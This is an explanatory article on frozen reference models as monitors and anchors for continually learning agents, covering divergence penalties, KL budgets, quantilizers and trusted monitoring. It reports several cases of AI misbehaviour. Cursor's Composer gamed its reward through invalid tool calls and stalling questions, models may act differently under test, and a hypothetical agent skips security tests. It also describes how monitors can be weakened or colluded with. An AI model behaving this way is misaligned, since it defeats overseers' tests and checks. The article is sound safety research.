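# Frozen reference models as trusted monitors of continually learning agents

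## What is a frozen reference model, and why would a learning agent need one?

A frozen reference model is a saved copy of an AI model that its developers have tested and then stopped changing. It is useful when a second copy, identical at first, keeps changing while people use it. Engineers can use the frozen copy to restrain the changing one, measure how much it has changed, and check what it does.

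The idea belongs to research on language model agents, programs that use a large language model (LLM) to plan, call tools such as a terminal or web browser, and act on the results. A *learning agent* is one whose weights or stored memory keep changing during use. The *frozen copy* is the fixed, audited version it started from. Few studies test the full arrangement, so most of what researchers know about it comes from studies of its separate parts.

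### From a fixed product to a moving one

An LLM's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a text. Training means adjusting those numbers. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, then adjust the weights further so that it behaves as they want, for instance by using human ratings of its answers. They then freeze the weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because of the freeze, evaluators are meant to be testing the same model that users get, and the test report holds until the developer ships a new version. A chatbot that seems to remember someone is looking up notes in a separate database, and its weights do not change, as the news site Transformer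 explains in *Teaching AI to learn*.

Continual learning makes persistent updates to a model during deployment, so its weights are no longer frozen. The Oxford essay imagines a coding assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, its weights differ from the ones that evaluators tested, even if nobody has attacked it. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users push back on refusals, usually for legitimate reasons, and if user satisfaction drives the updates, the assistant refuses less often.

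The essay gives no data to support these thought experiments. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, cites evidence that experience from benign tasks can make agents less safe, both on the web and in embodied settings, where the agent controls a body. The usual word for such change is *drift*, which covers any change in the agent's behaviour or values since the frozen copy was saved, wanted or not.

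### Where the learning sits

Chen and colleagues describe an agent at any moment by four components: its model parameters, memory, tools and skills, and workflow rules. Updating any of them can change the agent's later behavior. Which component changed matters a good deal for a frozen copy.

Updates to the weights themselves have the broadest effects. New learning can overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The lost knowledge can include what the model learned about refusing harmful requests because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, no barrier separates "safety weights" from "capability weights".

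A method that uses fewer computing resources leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small module, called an adapter, on top of them. A popular kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). According to Transformer, a LoRA adapter takes about as much storage as a short phone video and works better for small changes than for large new skills. LoRA is useful here because the tested model stays intact, and an engineer can recover it by detaching the adapter.

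An agent with *written memory* saves notes, files or prompts and reads them later, without changing its weights. Coding agents already do this with instruction files that persist between sessions. Anyone with access can open such a file, find the line that caused a problem and delete it.

*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes an in-between design, a Google architecture that updates its core memory while it runs. A small module adjusts its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Those weights serve as memory, but nobody can read them as they would read a note.

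A 2026 post by the research group Aether, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, draws two distinctions between kinds of updates. Updates are *unbounded* if the agent can move arbitrarily far from the checkpoint its developers tested (a saved state of the model's weights), and *bounded* if something stops it. Updates are *legible* if a person or another model can see what the agent learned, and *inscrutable* otherwise. Both distinctions are matters of degree. The risks are worst when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable, because no one can then tell what changed or simply remove it.

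Text is usually easier to read than weights, but Aether notes a drawback: an agent that stores everything it learns in files could copy its acquired personality elsewhere without stealing any weights. Weights may also become easier to read. The Hindustan Times, in *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, reports a claim from November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, determined from the weights alone that a small model had been trained to play Pong, and repaired a fault in another. Both models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and a weight update to a frontier-sized agent is still nearly impossible to interpret.

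### How close deployed systems come

Most released models still have fixed weights, as Chen and colleagues confirm in their October 2026 survey. According to the Oxford essay in January, continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably some way off. By the spring, one commercial product had come closer to it than the essay suggests.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, published by Cursor on 26 March 2026, describes training Composer on live use. Composer is Cursor's own coding model, and Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model's outputs a numerical reward and makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' responses into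 rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the results are good. For Composer 1.5, Cursor reports that the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest and self-reported, but they come from a product in daily use.

Unlike the imaginary assistant that changes with every click, each Composer checkpoint stays fixed for a few hours, and tests run between one checkpoint and the next. The tests are meant to catch an update that is worse than the previous checkpoint, so the baseline moves along with the model. At five hours a cycle, six months could produce about 870 checkpoints. Each could pass against its predecessor even if the last differed greatly from the first. The post describes no test against a fixed older version, which a frozen copy would make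 possible.

Composer also drifted in ways that Cursor had to correct. The training pipeline originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. The editing rate would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues say they are also exploring versions of Composer for single organisations.

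Other work is still experimental. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) argues that existing models cannot move what they pick up in context into their long-term parameters, and proposes an offline "sleep" phase that does so. The experiments used open models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, and Google has announced no product. The Rio Times, in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), covers a November preprint in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but the model withdrew its edit at the end of five of the eight sessions under that protocol. Each session began from the original weights, and the researchers measured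 each gain against the original model, which therefore served as a frozen reference. They want a person to approve every model made this way. No one appears to have replicated this small experiment.

Whether agents will need weight updates at all is disputed. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that they will. AI companies spend roughly 30 to 50% of their computing power on serving users, and their models learn almost nothing from it, although deployment offers the most valuable lessons. The episode also presents the opposing view. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so if an agent could hold six months of work in its context window (the text it can take in at once), its weights would not need to change. The episode replies that an ever-growing context will not scale. If that reply is wrong,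 most learning will stay in text and the problem will be milder.

Aether thinks AI companies are somewhat unlikely to give the public agents with unbounded, opaque updates. It finds it plausible that companies would keep such agents mostly internal and release tested snapshots, unless competitors or open-source developers pressure them to do otherwise. If companies do keep the agents internal, their own staff would be the first to need a frozen copy.

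### The last-mover advantage

Safety measures today come last. A developer filters the training data, trains the model, corrects its behaviour, tests it and releases it, and nothing afterwards alters the weights that the tests covered. Aether calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning takes it away. (Models with openly published weights never fully had it, since anyone can train them further.)

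Continual learning first weakens testing before release. Evaluators can now run a model through thousands of scenarios, but an agent in use may carry months of accumulated memory. Evaluators could fabricate a memory of the same size, though they would struggle to fabricate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. They could instead test the agent at intervals after release, but this would be expensive.

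Data filtering also becomes less effective when an agent learns on the job. Developers can keep dangerous material out of the training text, but the agent can pick it up later, perhaps from a malicious user who supplies it one harmless-looking piece at a time. The third safeguard to weaken is AI control, a family of methods for getting useful work out of an untrusted model. Some of these methods use one copy of a model to check another, on the assumption that the two are equally capable. That assumption fails if only the working copy has a long private memory, but sharing the memory with both copies gives them a channel through which to collude.

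How serious this problem is depends on the design, and Aether is cautiously optimistic that testing before release will be enough where updates are text-based and well bounded. A frozen copy preserves the one version that the safety team had the final say over, but it doesn't give the team the final say over what the agent becomes as it keeps learning.

### Limit, compare, watch

Suppose a coding agent starts at a software company in January and learns there for six months. Its developer tested and saved the January version. By the end of June, the agent uses the company's internal libraries fluently and follows company conventions that don't appear in any public code. It has also learned that its changes go through faster when it skips a slow set of security tests.

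The developer could have used the January copy to *limit* the agent all along. One way is a divergence penalty, a training term that lowers the agent's score as it moves away from the copy. Another is a fixed cap on that distance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a similar rule for regulation, called drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state and trigger a new evaluation if it strayed too far. The Initiative concedes that none of its proposals is fully developed. A limit of this kind also doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, so it would hold back the agent's learning of house conventions as well as its skipping of tests.

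To *compare*, an engineer gives the June agent and the January copy the same tickets and looks for differences in their behavior. In this case, only the copy runs the slow tests. A major advantage of this method is that it can reveal a fault the engineer didn't suspect. However, most differences will be wanted, so someone has to find the bad one among them.

To *watch* the agent, the developer uses the copy as a monitor, a model that reads the agent's actions or reasoning and scores them for signs of misbehaviour. *Trusted monitoring* means using a model believed to be safe, though often weaker, to monitor one not assumed to be safe. Aether explains that such a monitor's weights should stay fixed and that it should see as little as possible of the agent's memories, because weight updates or exposure to those memories could undermine the reasons for trusting it. The agent must not learn from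 the monitor's scores either, because that would give it practice at getting past the monitor.

The copy is useful for comparison because its knowledge dates from January, but this also makes it a weaker monitor. It has had no exposure to the internal libraries, so a command that wipes a customer database through a company tool may score no higher than a dozen harmless commands that are just as unfamiliar. This difference in skill and knowledge between agent and monitor is the *capability gap*, and it tends to widen as long as the agent keeps improving.

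### What an audit covers

All three uses depend on the reference model having been audited, but an audit shows less than it seems to. It is a finite set of tests on one fixed set of weights. It can show that the model refused certain requests and completed certain tasks under the test conditions, but not that the model is safe on untested inputs. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

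A model may also behave differently under test than in use. Federico Cassano, research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in it. If a model passes its audit because it behaved differently under test, the frozen copy keeps the fault that the audit missed. An agent that stays close to the copy shares that fault, so comparing the two does not reveal it.

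Freezing does let auditors keep testing a model. A learning agent may learn from repeated tests and get better at passing them, a problem that the Oxford essay raises against continuous evaluation. Testing does not change a frozen copy, so if someone invents a better test in May, auditors can still run it on the model from January.

### Measuring the distance

To speak of "near" and "far", engineers need a number. A model's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its next token or action in each situation. The learning agent and the frozen copy are two policies, and for any given text one can ask both how likely each next token is. The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*: the average log ratio between the agent's probabilities and the copy's, over what the agent produces. With p for the agent's probability of a token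 x and q for the copy's,

KL(agent ‖ copy) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

The natural logarithm makes the unit the *nat*. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the agent gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 while the copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence averaged over what the agent would produce is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. If the average runs over what the copy would produce instead, the result is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on direction, so a quoted figure is ambiguous unless the direction is given.

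The direction matters most for behaviour that the copy would almost never show. If the copy's probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001 while the agent's stay at 0.5 and 0.5, the agent-first figure rises to 2.76 nats, and it would keep rising without limit as the copy's second probability approached zero. The copy-first figure is only 0.69 nats and can barely rise further. The agent-first version therefore suits a safeguard against new behaviour better. It is also easier to estimate, by recording what the agent writes as it works and comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to each token.

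If an agent's notes change but its weights don't, a frozen copy that reads the same notes has a divergence of exactly zero from the agent. The divergence therefore means little unless we specify which notes the copy can read.

A *rollout* is one complete run of an agent on a task, including everything it writes and does. The divergence over a whole rollout is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. If a rollout has 10,000 tokens, and the agent and the copy agree exactly except at twenty places like the first example, the total is about 10 nats. The total is also 10 nats if the agent differs from the copy by a thousandth of a nat at every token, perhaps because it has learned the company's style of naming variables. An engineer can't tell from the total whether the twenty places were calls to a new library or decisions to skip the security tests.

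## How does a divergence penalty hold an agent near its frozen copy?

A divergence penalty reduces the reward that each rollout earns during training. The agent can still learn something new if the reward for it outweighs the penalty.

Developers adopted the divergence penalty for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained to predict human ratings, supplies the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model that maximises only the predicted rating may exploit the predictor's errors. The penalty keeps the model close to a reference, often a copy of itself from before reinforcement learning began. None of the experiments below used a reference that anyone had audited for safety.

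### Scoring a rollout

The calculation has four steps.

1. The agent completes a rollout, and the program records the probability that the agent gave to each token it wrote.
2. The frozen copy processes the same text. It writes nothing, but the program reads off the probability it would have given to each of those tokens.
3. For every token, the program computes ln(agent's probability / copy's probability), then adds up the results.
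4. It multiplies the sum by a coefficient, β (beta), and subtracts the product from the reward.

Suppose the coding agent from the last section writes a rollout in which the two models disagree at three tokens. The first begins a command that skips the security tests. The agent gave it a probability of 0.5 and the copy gave it 0.02, so the log ratio is 3.22. The second calls a company library, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, which adds 1.10. The agent was less confident than the copy about the third, 0.6 against 0.9, which subtracts 0.41. The sum is 3.91, so with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the rollout's reward by 0.39. The sum for a single rollout can be negative, but its average over everything the agent might write is the KL divergence, which is never negative.

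The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the rollout, while the penalty applies to each token. Training therefore gets some indication of where the agent departed from the copy, but not of whether the departure was good. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive the resulting update, which raises or lowers the probability of an output in proportion to its reward minus β times its log ratio. As the agent moves further from the copy on an output, the push towards that output weakens.

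According to Wang and colleagues, standard RLHF holds four models in memory at once: the agent, the frozen copy, the reward model and a value model that estimates future reward. An agent that learns through a LoRA adapter can avoid most of the extra memory for the copy, because switching the adapter off restores the frozen model.

Deducting the penalty from the reward can also discourage long rollouts, because a longer text has more log ratios to add up. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for this reason, recipes for reasoning models often make the penalty a separate term in the training loss.

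### What the agent becomes if training runs to the end

Write r(y) for the reward of an output y. The objective is

J(agent) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(agent ‖ copy),

where E is the average over outputs that the agent produces. If the agent could take on any probabilities whatever, exactly one policy would maximise J:

best(y) = copy(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of copy(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives ln copy(y) = ln best(y) − r(y)/β + ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reward and leaves

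J(agent) = β · ln Z − β · KL(agent ‖ best).

The quantity β · ln Z is the same for every agent. The KL divergence is zero when the agent matches the best policy and positive otherwise, so J is highest when they match.

For example, a question might have two possible answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The frozen copy gives the first a probability of 0.01 and the second 0.99.

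| β | Probability of the rewarded answer at the optimum | KL divergence from the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 nats |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.1 nats |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 nats |

At β = 0.2, the rewarded answer has a weight of 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48 and the other has a weight of 0.99, so the rewarded answer's probability is 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99) = 0.60. After the deduction, the rewarded answer is worth 1 − 0.2 × ln(0.60/0.01) = 0.18 and the other is worth 0 − 0.2 × ln(0.40/0.99) = 0.18, so moving more probability in either direction gains nothing.

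The reward multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by exp(1/β). The factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.2 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. These values of β are high by current standards. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as typical of training with checkable answers and treats β = 1 as a stress test. Huang and colleagues cite 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Even at 0.04 the factor is about 72 billion, so an agent trained all the way to the optimum would almost always give the rewarded answer, however rare it was in the copy. A penalty that small can slow the agent's move away from the copy, but it hardly changes the final result on questions like this one.

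The same arithmetic applies if the rewarded answer is skipping the security tests. If the copy skips them once in a hundred rollouts, training the agent to skip them every time adds only −ln 0.01 = 4.6 nats to the divergence, so the penalty may not stop a rare harm from becoming routine.

The same β also has different effects on different models and tasks. Dymetman calculates the β that would make 90% of outputs correct at the optimum. It is about 0.23 if the copy is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if the copy is right half the time. If the copy is already right 90% of the time, β is infinite, because the agent doesn't need to change at all. He suggests choosing the target percentage first and calculating β from it, which requires an estimate of how often the copy succeeds. A deployed agent works on many kinds of task, and a single β would keep it closer to the copy on some than on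 others.

### New habits and lost habits

The standard penalty uses the agent-first divergence, known as reverse KL, which penalizes the agent for outputs the copy would be unlikely to produce. The copy-first divergence, or forward KL, penalizes the agent for no longer producing outputs the copy would be likely to produce.

Suppose the January copy runs the slow security tests on 90% of tickets and skips them on 10%. By June, the agent runs them on only one ticket in a thousand. The agent-first divergence is then 2.3 nats and the copy-first divergence is 5.9. If the agent runs them on one ticket in a million, the agent-first divergence is still 2.3 nats, but the copy-first divergence rises to 12.1. The agent-first penalty stays small because the copy already skipped the tests on 10% of tickets. This penalty is good at discouraging behavior that the copy would almost never produce, but it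 does little to preserve a habit that the copy followed most of the time.

In theory, the optimal policy should preserve the variety of the copy's behaviour, because two outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities the copy gave them, however small β is. Dymetman argues that real training tends to lose this property, because a neural network can't represent every possible policy, and concentrating on one correct answer is much easier to learn than spreading probability over all of them in the right proportions.

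Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy model. There are 27 sequences of three tokens, and the nine whose first and last tokens match count as correct. The learner sees only the previous token when it chooses the next one, so it can't reproduce the copy's distribution over the nine. At β = 0.5, its probability is spread over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, three sequences hold 97% of it, and at β = 0.1 a single sequence does. The copy's proportions would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences that the learner abandoned at β = 0.2. Other policies within the learner's reach matched those proportions much better, but the objective didn't select them. Dymetman offers this as a qualitative prediction for large models, and a toy model this small can't establish more.

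The theorems in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) appear to contradict this picture, but their divergence measures the distance to a training target rather than to a frozen copy. The paper studies a model with one old behaviour and one new one. It proves that forward-KL training on new data alone erases the old behaviour, while reverse-KL training keeps it. The forward-KL target contains only the new behaviour, whereas the reverse-KL target includes the old one by construction. Consistent with Dymetman, the paper also shows that one reward-driven method can still lose a lower-reward behaviour if its anchor is too weak.

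### Stability against learning

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the penalty's strength. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and DAPO, a widely used RL recipe with no divergence penalty. They first trained the model until its average score over 32 attempts per problem peaked on AIME24, a set of competition problems from 2024. Further training kept raising the reward on the training problems while the AIME24 score fell. The model was learning patterns that worked on the training problems but failed elsewhere. The usual kind of reward flaw doesn't explain this, because both the reward and the AIME24 score depended on whether the final answer was right.

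Huang and colleagues then restarted from the peak checkpoint with a penalty, using that checkpoint as the reference. With β at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the fall. With β at 1.0, the score held steady, but the model stopped improving. A second way of estimating the divergence gave the same pattern. After 100 steps, a larger β had shrunk the agent-first divergence drastically and the copy-first divergence much less, as one would expect if the model was dropping some of its reference's methods.

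They also tried the original base model as the reference, and performance deteriorated rapidly, a result they report in a footnote without figures. This condition is the most like a frozen-copy safeguard, which ties the agent to its starting point. Part of the damage may come from introducing the penalty late, when the model had already moved well away from its base. This would not happen to an agent that trained under the penalty from the start.

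These experiments measure mathematical skill and include no tests of safety, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests or takes dangerous shortcuts. At β = 1.0, the agent learns almost nothing, so the company has paid for training that didn't produce the learning agent it wanted. A safety team might still be content with that setting, since an agent that hardly changes has little opportunity to drift.

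How much a strong penalty limits learning also depends on the copy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests six values of β, from 0.001 to 0.3, on a model with half a billion parameters, and compares the penalty with replay, which means rehearsing correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, the starting model already produced varied solutions. With β at 0.3, the trained model kept that variety and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts, slightly more than the 79.7% with replay. On another task, MathIR, it solved only 20.7% with the same β, against 81.6% with replay. Staying near the copy does little harm where its behaviour is already good, but a learning agent has most to learn where that behaviour is poor.

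### Keeping the good part of the copy

Huang and colleagues' remedy uses the reference as a source of examples. The agent normally writes 16 solutions for each training problem. Their method, ARMOR, samples up to four solutions from the reference, checks the answers, and adds a correct one. Because every batch includes such a solution, the agent keeps practicing methods it might otherwise drop. ARMOR has no penalty term. It calculates updates as if the solutions came from a blend of the agent and the reference, with the agent making up about 94% for the 7B model.

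Another 200 steps with ARMOR from the peak checkpoint raised the AIME24 score from 37.1 to 43.0. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer model, the score rose from 37.0 to 48.1. Huang and colleagues chose the checkpoints by their AIME24 scores, which biases those results upward, but scores on two other mathematics tests rose as well. General knowledge and science scores also rose in those runs, though both fell by one to two points in runs that combined ARMOR with a different RL algorithm. The blend alone did not prevent the eventual collapse, but adding the reference's solutions did, which required about 25% more sampling. Periodically resetting the reference to a newer checkpoint improved the results further.

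The reference's solutions had to be correct, because when Huang and colleagues included wrong ones, training pushed the agent away from the reference and became less stable. A program can check an answer in mathematics. For the coding agent, someone would have to decide which of the copy's rollouts count as good conduct, and checking that a rollout was safe is much harder than checking a sum.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, keeps the penalty but narrows it. If c is the probability that the copy answers correctly and a the probability that the agent does, the copy-first divergence splits exactly into

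KL(copy ‖ agent) = KL(c ‖ a) + c · KL(among correct answers) + (1 − c) · KL(among incorrect answers).

The term KL(c ‖ a) holds the agent's success rate near the copy's, which is unhelpful if the copy often fails. The term for incorrect answers keeps the agent's mistakes in the same proportions as the copy's. The proposed method, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), penalises only changes in how the agent spreads its probability over correct answers. In the two-answer example at β = 0.2, the rewarded answer's optimal probability is 60% under the ordinary agent-first penalty and 80% under the copy-first penalty, while CoKL allows it to reach 100%.

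To test this, the researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics, froze a copy of each, and then trained the models on general chat. They applied each penalty only to stored mathematics problems, not to the chat training. Each cell below gives the average mathematics score, then the chat score. The chat scores come from a reward model, so they are comparable only within a column.

| Method | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
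|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| Agent-first penalty | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
| Copy-first penalty | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

Without a penalty, the smallest model lost nearly all its mathematical ability while it learned to chat. CoKL preserved most of that ability without making the model worse at chat. Its advantage over the plain copy-first penalty was real for the smallest model but very small at 4 billion parameters, where the two were level on mathematics. So for the two larger models, the direction of the penalty mattered more than the restriction to correct answers. The agent-first penalty did worst of the three at every size, and at 4 billion parameters it left the model weaker at mathematics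 than no penalty at all. Its coefficient was tuned on the 1.7-billion model, however, so it might have done better at 4 billion with a different value.

CoKL protects only abilities that someone has listed, along with prompts to exercise them and a way to check the answers. An engineer could in principle list refusals, but the experiments include none. CoKL also removes the direct limit on how the agent behaves when it is wrong, which a safety team may want to keep. If the agent's failures changed from harmless errors to destructive ones, CoKL would not penalize the change.

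### Recipes that leave the penalty out

Many developers have stopped using the penalty. DAPO omits it. *SWE-Master* (2026), a recipe for training software-engineering agents, also omits it to let the model optimize the reward more aggressively. Dymetman cites others who consider the penalty too conservative for models that reason at length. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), which trains agents for extended interactions, adding or removing the penalty made no noticeable difference to training.

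Other developers still find the penalty useful for stabilising training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes RL on a model with a trillion parameters, where removing the penalty caused training to fail catastrophically. The software that generated the rollouts and the software that computed the updates assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and without the penalty that gap grew without bound. *ReToolSQL* (2026) phases the penalty out while training a model that writes database queries. Without a penalty, the model's choices lost most of their variety within 40 steps, so the researchers set β to 0.005 at the start, cut it to 0.001 at step 40 and removed it at step 80. Accuracy then kept improving for longer than in the run without a penalty. This schedule suits a training run that ends, but it would make a poor safeguard because the restraint disappears just as the agent begins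 to move far from the copy.

Training recipes without a penalty usually still use clipping to limit the size of each update. But clipping compares the agent only with its previous version, so small changes can add up, as they can under Cursor's tests of Composer.

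## How much harm can a limit on divergence rule out?

A divergence penalty doesn't limit how far the agent can move from the frozen copy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.04, a fully trained agent could end up as far as 25 nats away. A *divergence budget* does set a limit, by capping the total KL divergence over a whole rollout. Suppose the January copy would wipe a customer database in one rollout out of a billion. If the agent stays within K nats of the copy, how often might it wipe the database?

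### From nats to probabilities

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove the relevant inequality in two steps. Here q is the probability that the copy causes the event during a rollout, and p is the probability that the agent does.

First, ignore everything about the rollout except whether the event happened. Discarding information can only make two policies harder to tell apart, so the divergence between the two yes-or-no outcomes is at most K:

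p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K.

Next, simplify the left side. It equals p · ln(1/q), plus a term that is never negative, plus p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p), which is never lower than −ln 2. So p · ln(1/q) − ln 2 ≤ K, and therefore

p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

For a one-in-a-billion event, ln(1/q) is 20.7. The table gives the limit from this formula and the exact limit, found by solving the first inequality numerically.

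| Budget for the whole rollout | Limit from the formula | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 8% | 6% |
| 10 nats | 52% | 52% |
| 20 nats | 99.9% | 97% |

The formula is loose for small budgets. Even at zero nats, when the agent and the copy are identical, it gives 3.3%. But the exact limits cannot be tightened, because an agent can reach them by causing the event with probability p and otherwise behaving as the copy would.

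A budget of 1 nat prevents the agent from wiping the database in more than 6% of rollouts, but even 6% is intolerable for that kind of accident. Keeping the rate below one in a million would require a budget of about 0.000006 nats for the whole rollout, which leaves almost no room to learn. Choosing a copy that is less likely to wipe the database lowers the limit only slowly, because the formula depends on the logarithm of q. If the copy would do so once in a billion billion rollouts, the limit at 10 nats falls from 52% to 26%.

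### The total matters, not the rate per token

A small divergence per token adds up over a long rollout. At 0.002 nats per token, the total is 1 nat over 500 tokens and 20 nats over 10,000. That increase raises the upper limit on the probability of our one-in-a-billion event from 6% to 97%.

The agent could also spend the whole 20 nats on one command, and the average would still be 0.002.

Even a cap on the total divergence per rollout resets with each new task. If the agent had a 6% chance of wiping the database in each rollout, the chance of at least one wipe in 100 rollouts would be over 99%.

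### Capping the ratio instead

Because KL divergence is an average, it can be small even when a few rollouts have large ratios. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit in a 2016 workshop paper on *quantilizers*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a base distribution might produce by their expected utility, then picks at random from the top few percent. If it picks from the top 1%, no action can be more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The expected harm from using the quantilizer is therefore at most 100 times the expected harm from using the base distribution.

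A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of the frozen copy's rollouts can make any event at most 100 times as likely, so a one-in-a-billion event stays at or below one in ten million. Its KL divergence from the frozen copy is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. An ordinary KL limit of 4.6 nats would let the same event happen 25% of the time, because the limit applies only to the average over rollouts. The agent could diverge by about 19 nats on a quarter of its rollouts and by almost nothing on the others.

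The cap has to apply to whole rollouts, because if each token could become 0.2% more likely, a sequence of 10,000 tokens could become about 480 million times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions, but it assumes a form of independence between costs, which seems doubtful for a coding agent whose early edits affect what it does later.

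*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model. A crude version would run the frozen copy 100 times on each task in a sandbox and keep the highest-scoring rollout. No rollout could become more than 100 times as likely as it is under the frozen copy, but the company would have to pay for 100 rollouts per task.

The larger drawback is lost usefulness. If the copy fixes a certain kind of bug once in 10,000 attempts, an agent under a cap of 100 can fix it at most 1% of the time. Under a KL budget of 10 nats, the agent could fix it nearly every time, since that takes only 9.2 nats. The same looseness that makes a KL budget unsafe lets the agent learn. *When to use quantilization* reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting, finding that quantilizing beats plain imitation only if some fairly common actions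 do much better than imitation does. This condition would often fail, because much of what an agent learns on the job is behavior that was very unlikely in the copy.

### Small budgets and faulty rewards

The bound describes what a budget permits. Whether training actually takes the agent there depends on the reward.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of a true value and an error. It shows that the effect of a limit on divergence depends on how often the error is extreme. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, very large values are rare, but not exponentially rare. For instance, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion outputs. If the agent raises that rate to once in 100,000, its average reward goes up by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the copy is only about 0.00015 nats.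 Almost all its outputs are the same as before, so it has become no more useful.

If the errors are *light-tailed* and independent of the true value, the outcome is much better, and relaxing the penalty makes the agent more useful. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would score unusually highly. An agent that produced the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its answers would diverge from its base by about 13 nats and gain only 0.026 in average reward. These results are somewhat reassuring about reward models from 2024, but not about rewards that come from users' clicks or a company's revenue.

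A bounded reward also prevents this failure, so it can't happen to a coding agent that scores 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing them. The next argument applies to bounded rewards too.

### Why a predictive model leaves room for simple misbehaviour

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the reference is a model that has learned to predict the actions of trusted humans. The humans act for a while, the model learns from what they do, and an RL agent then has to stay close to that model. The paper appeared in the 2025 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

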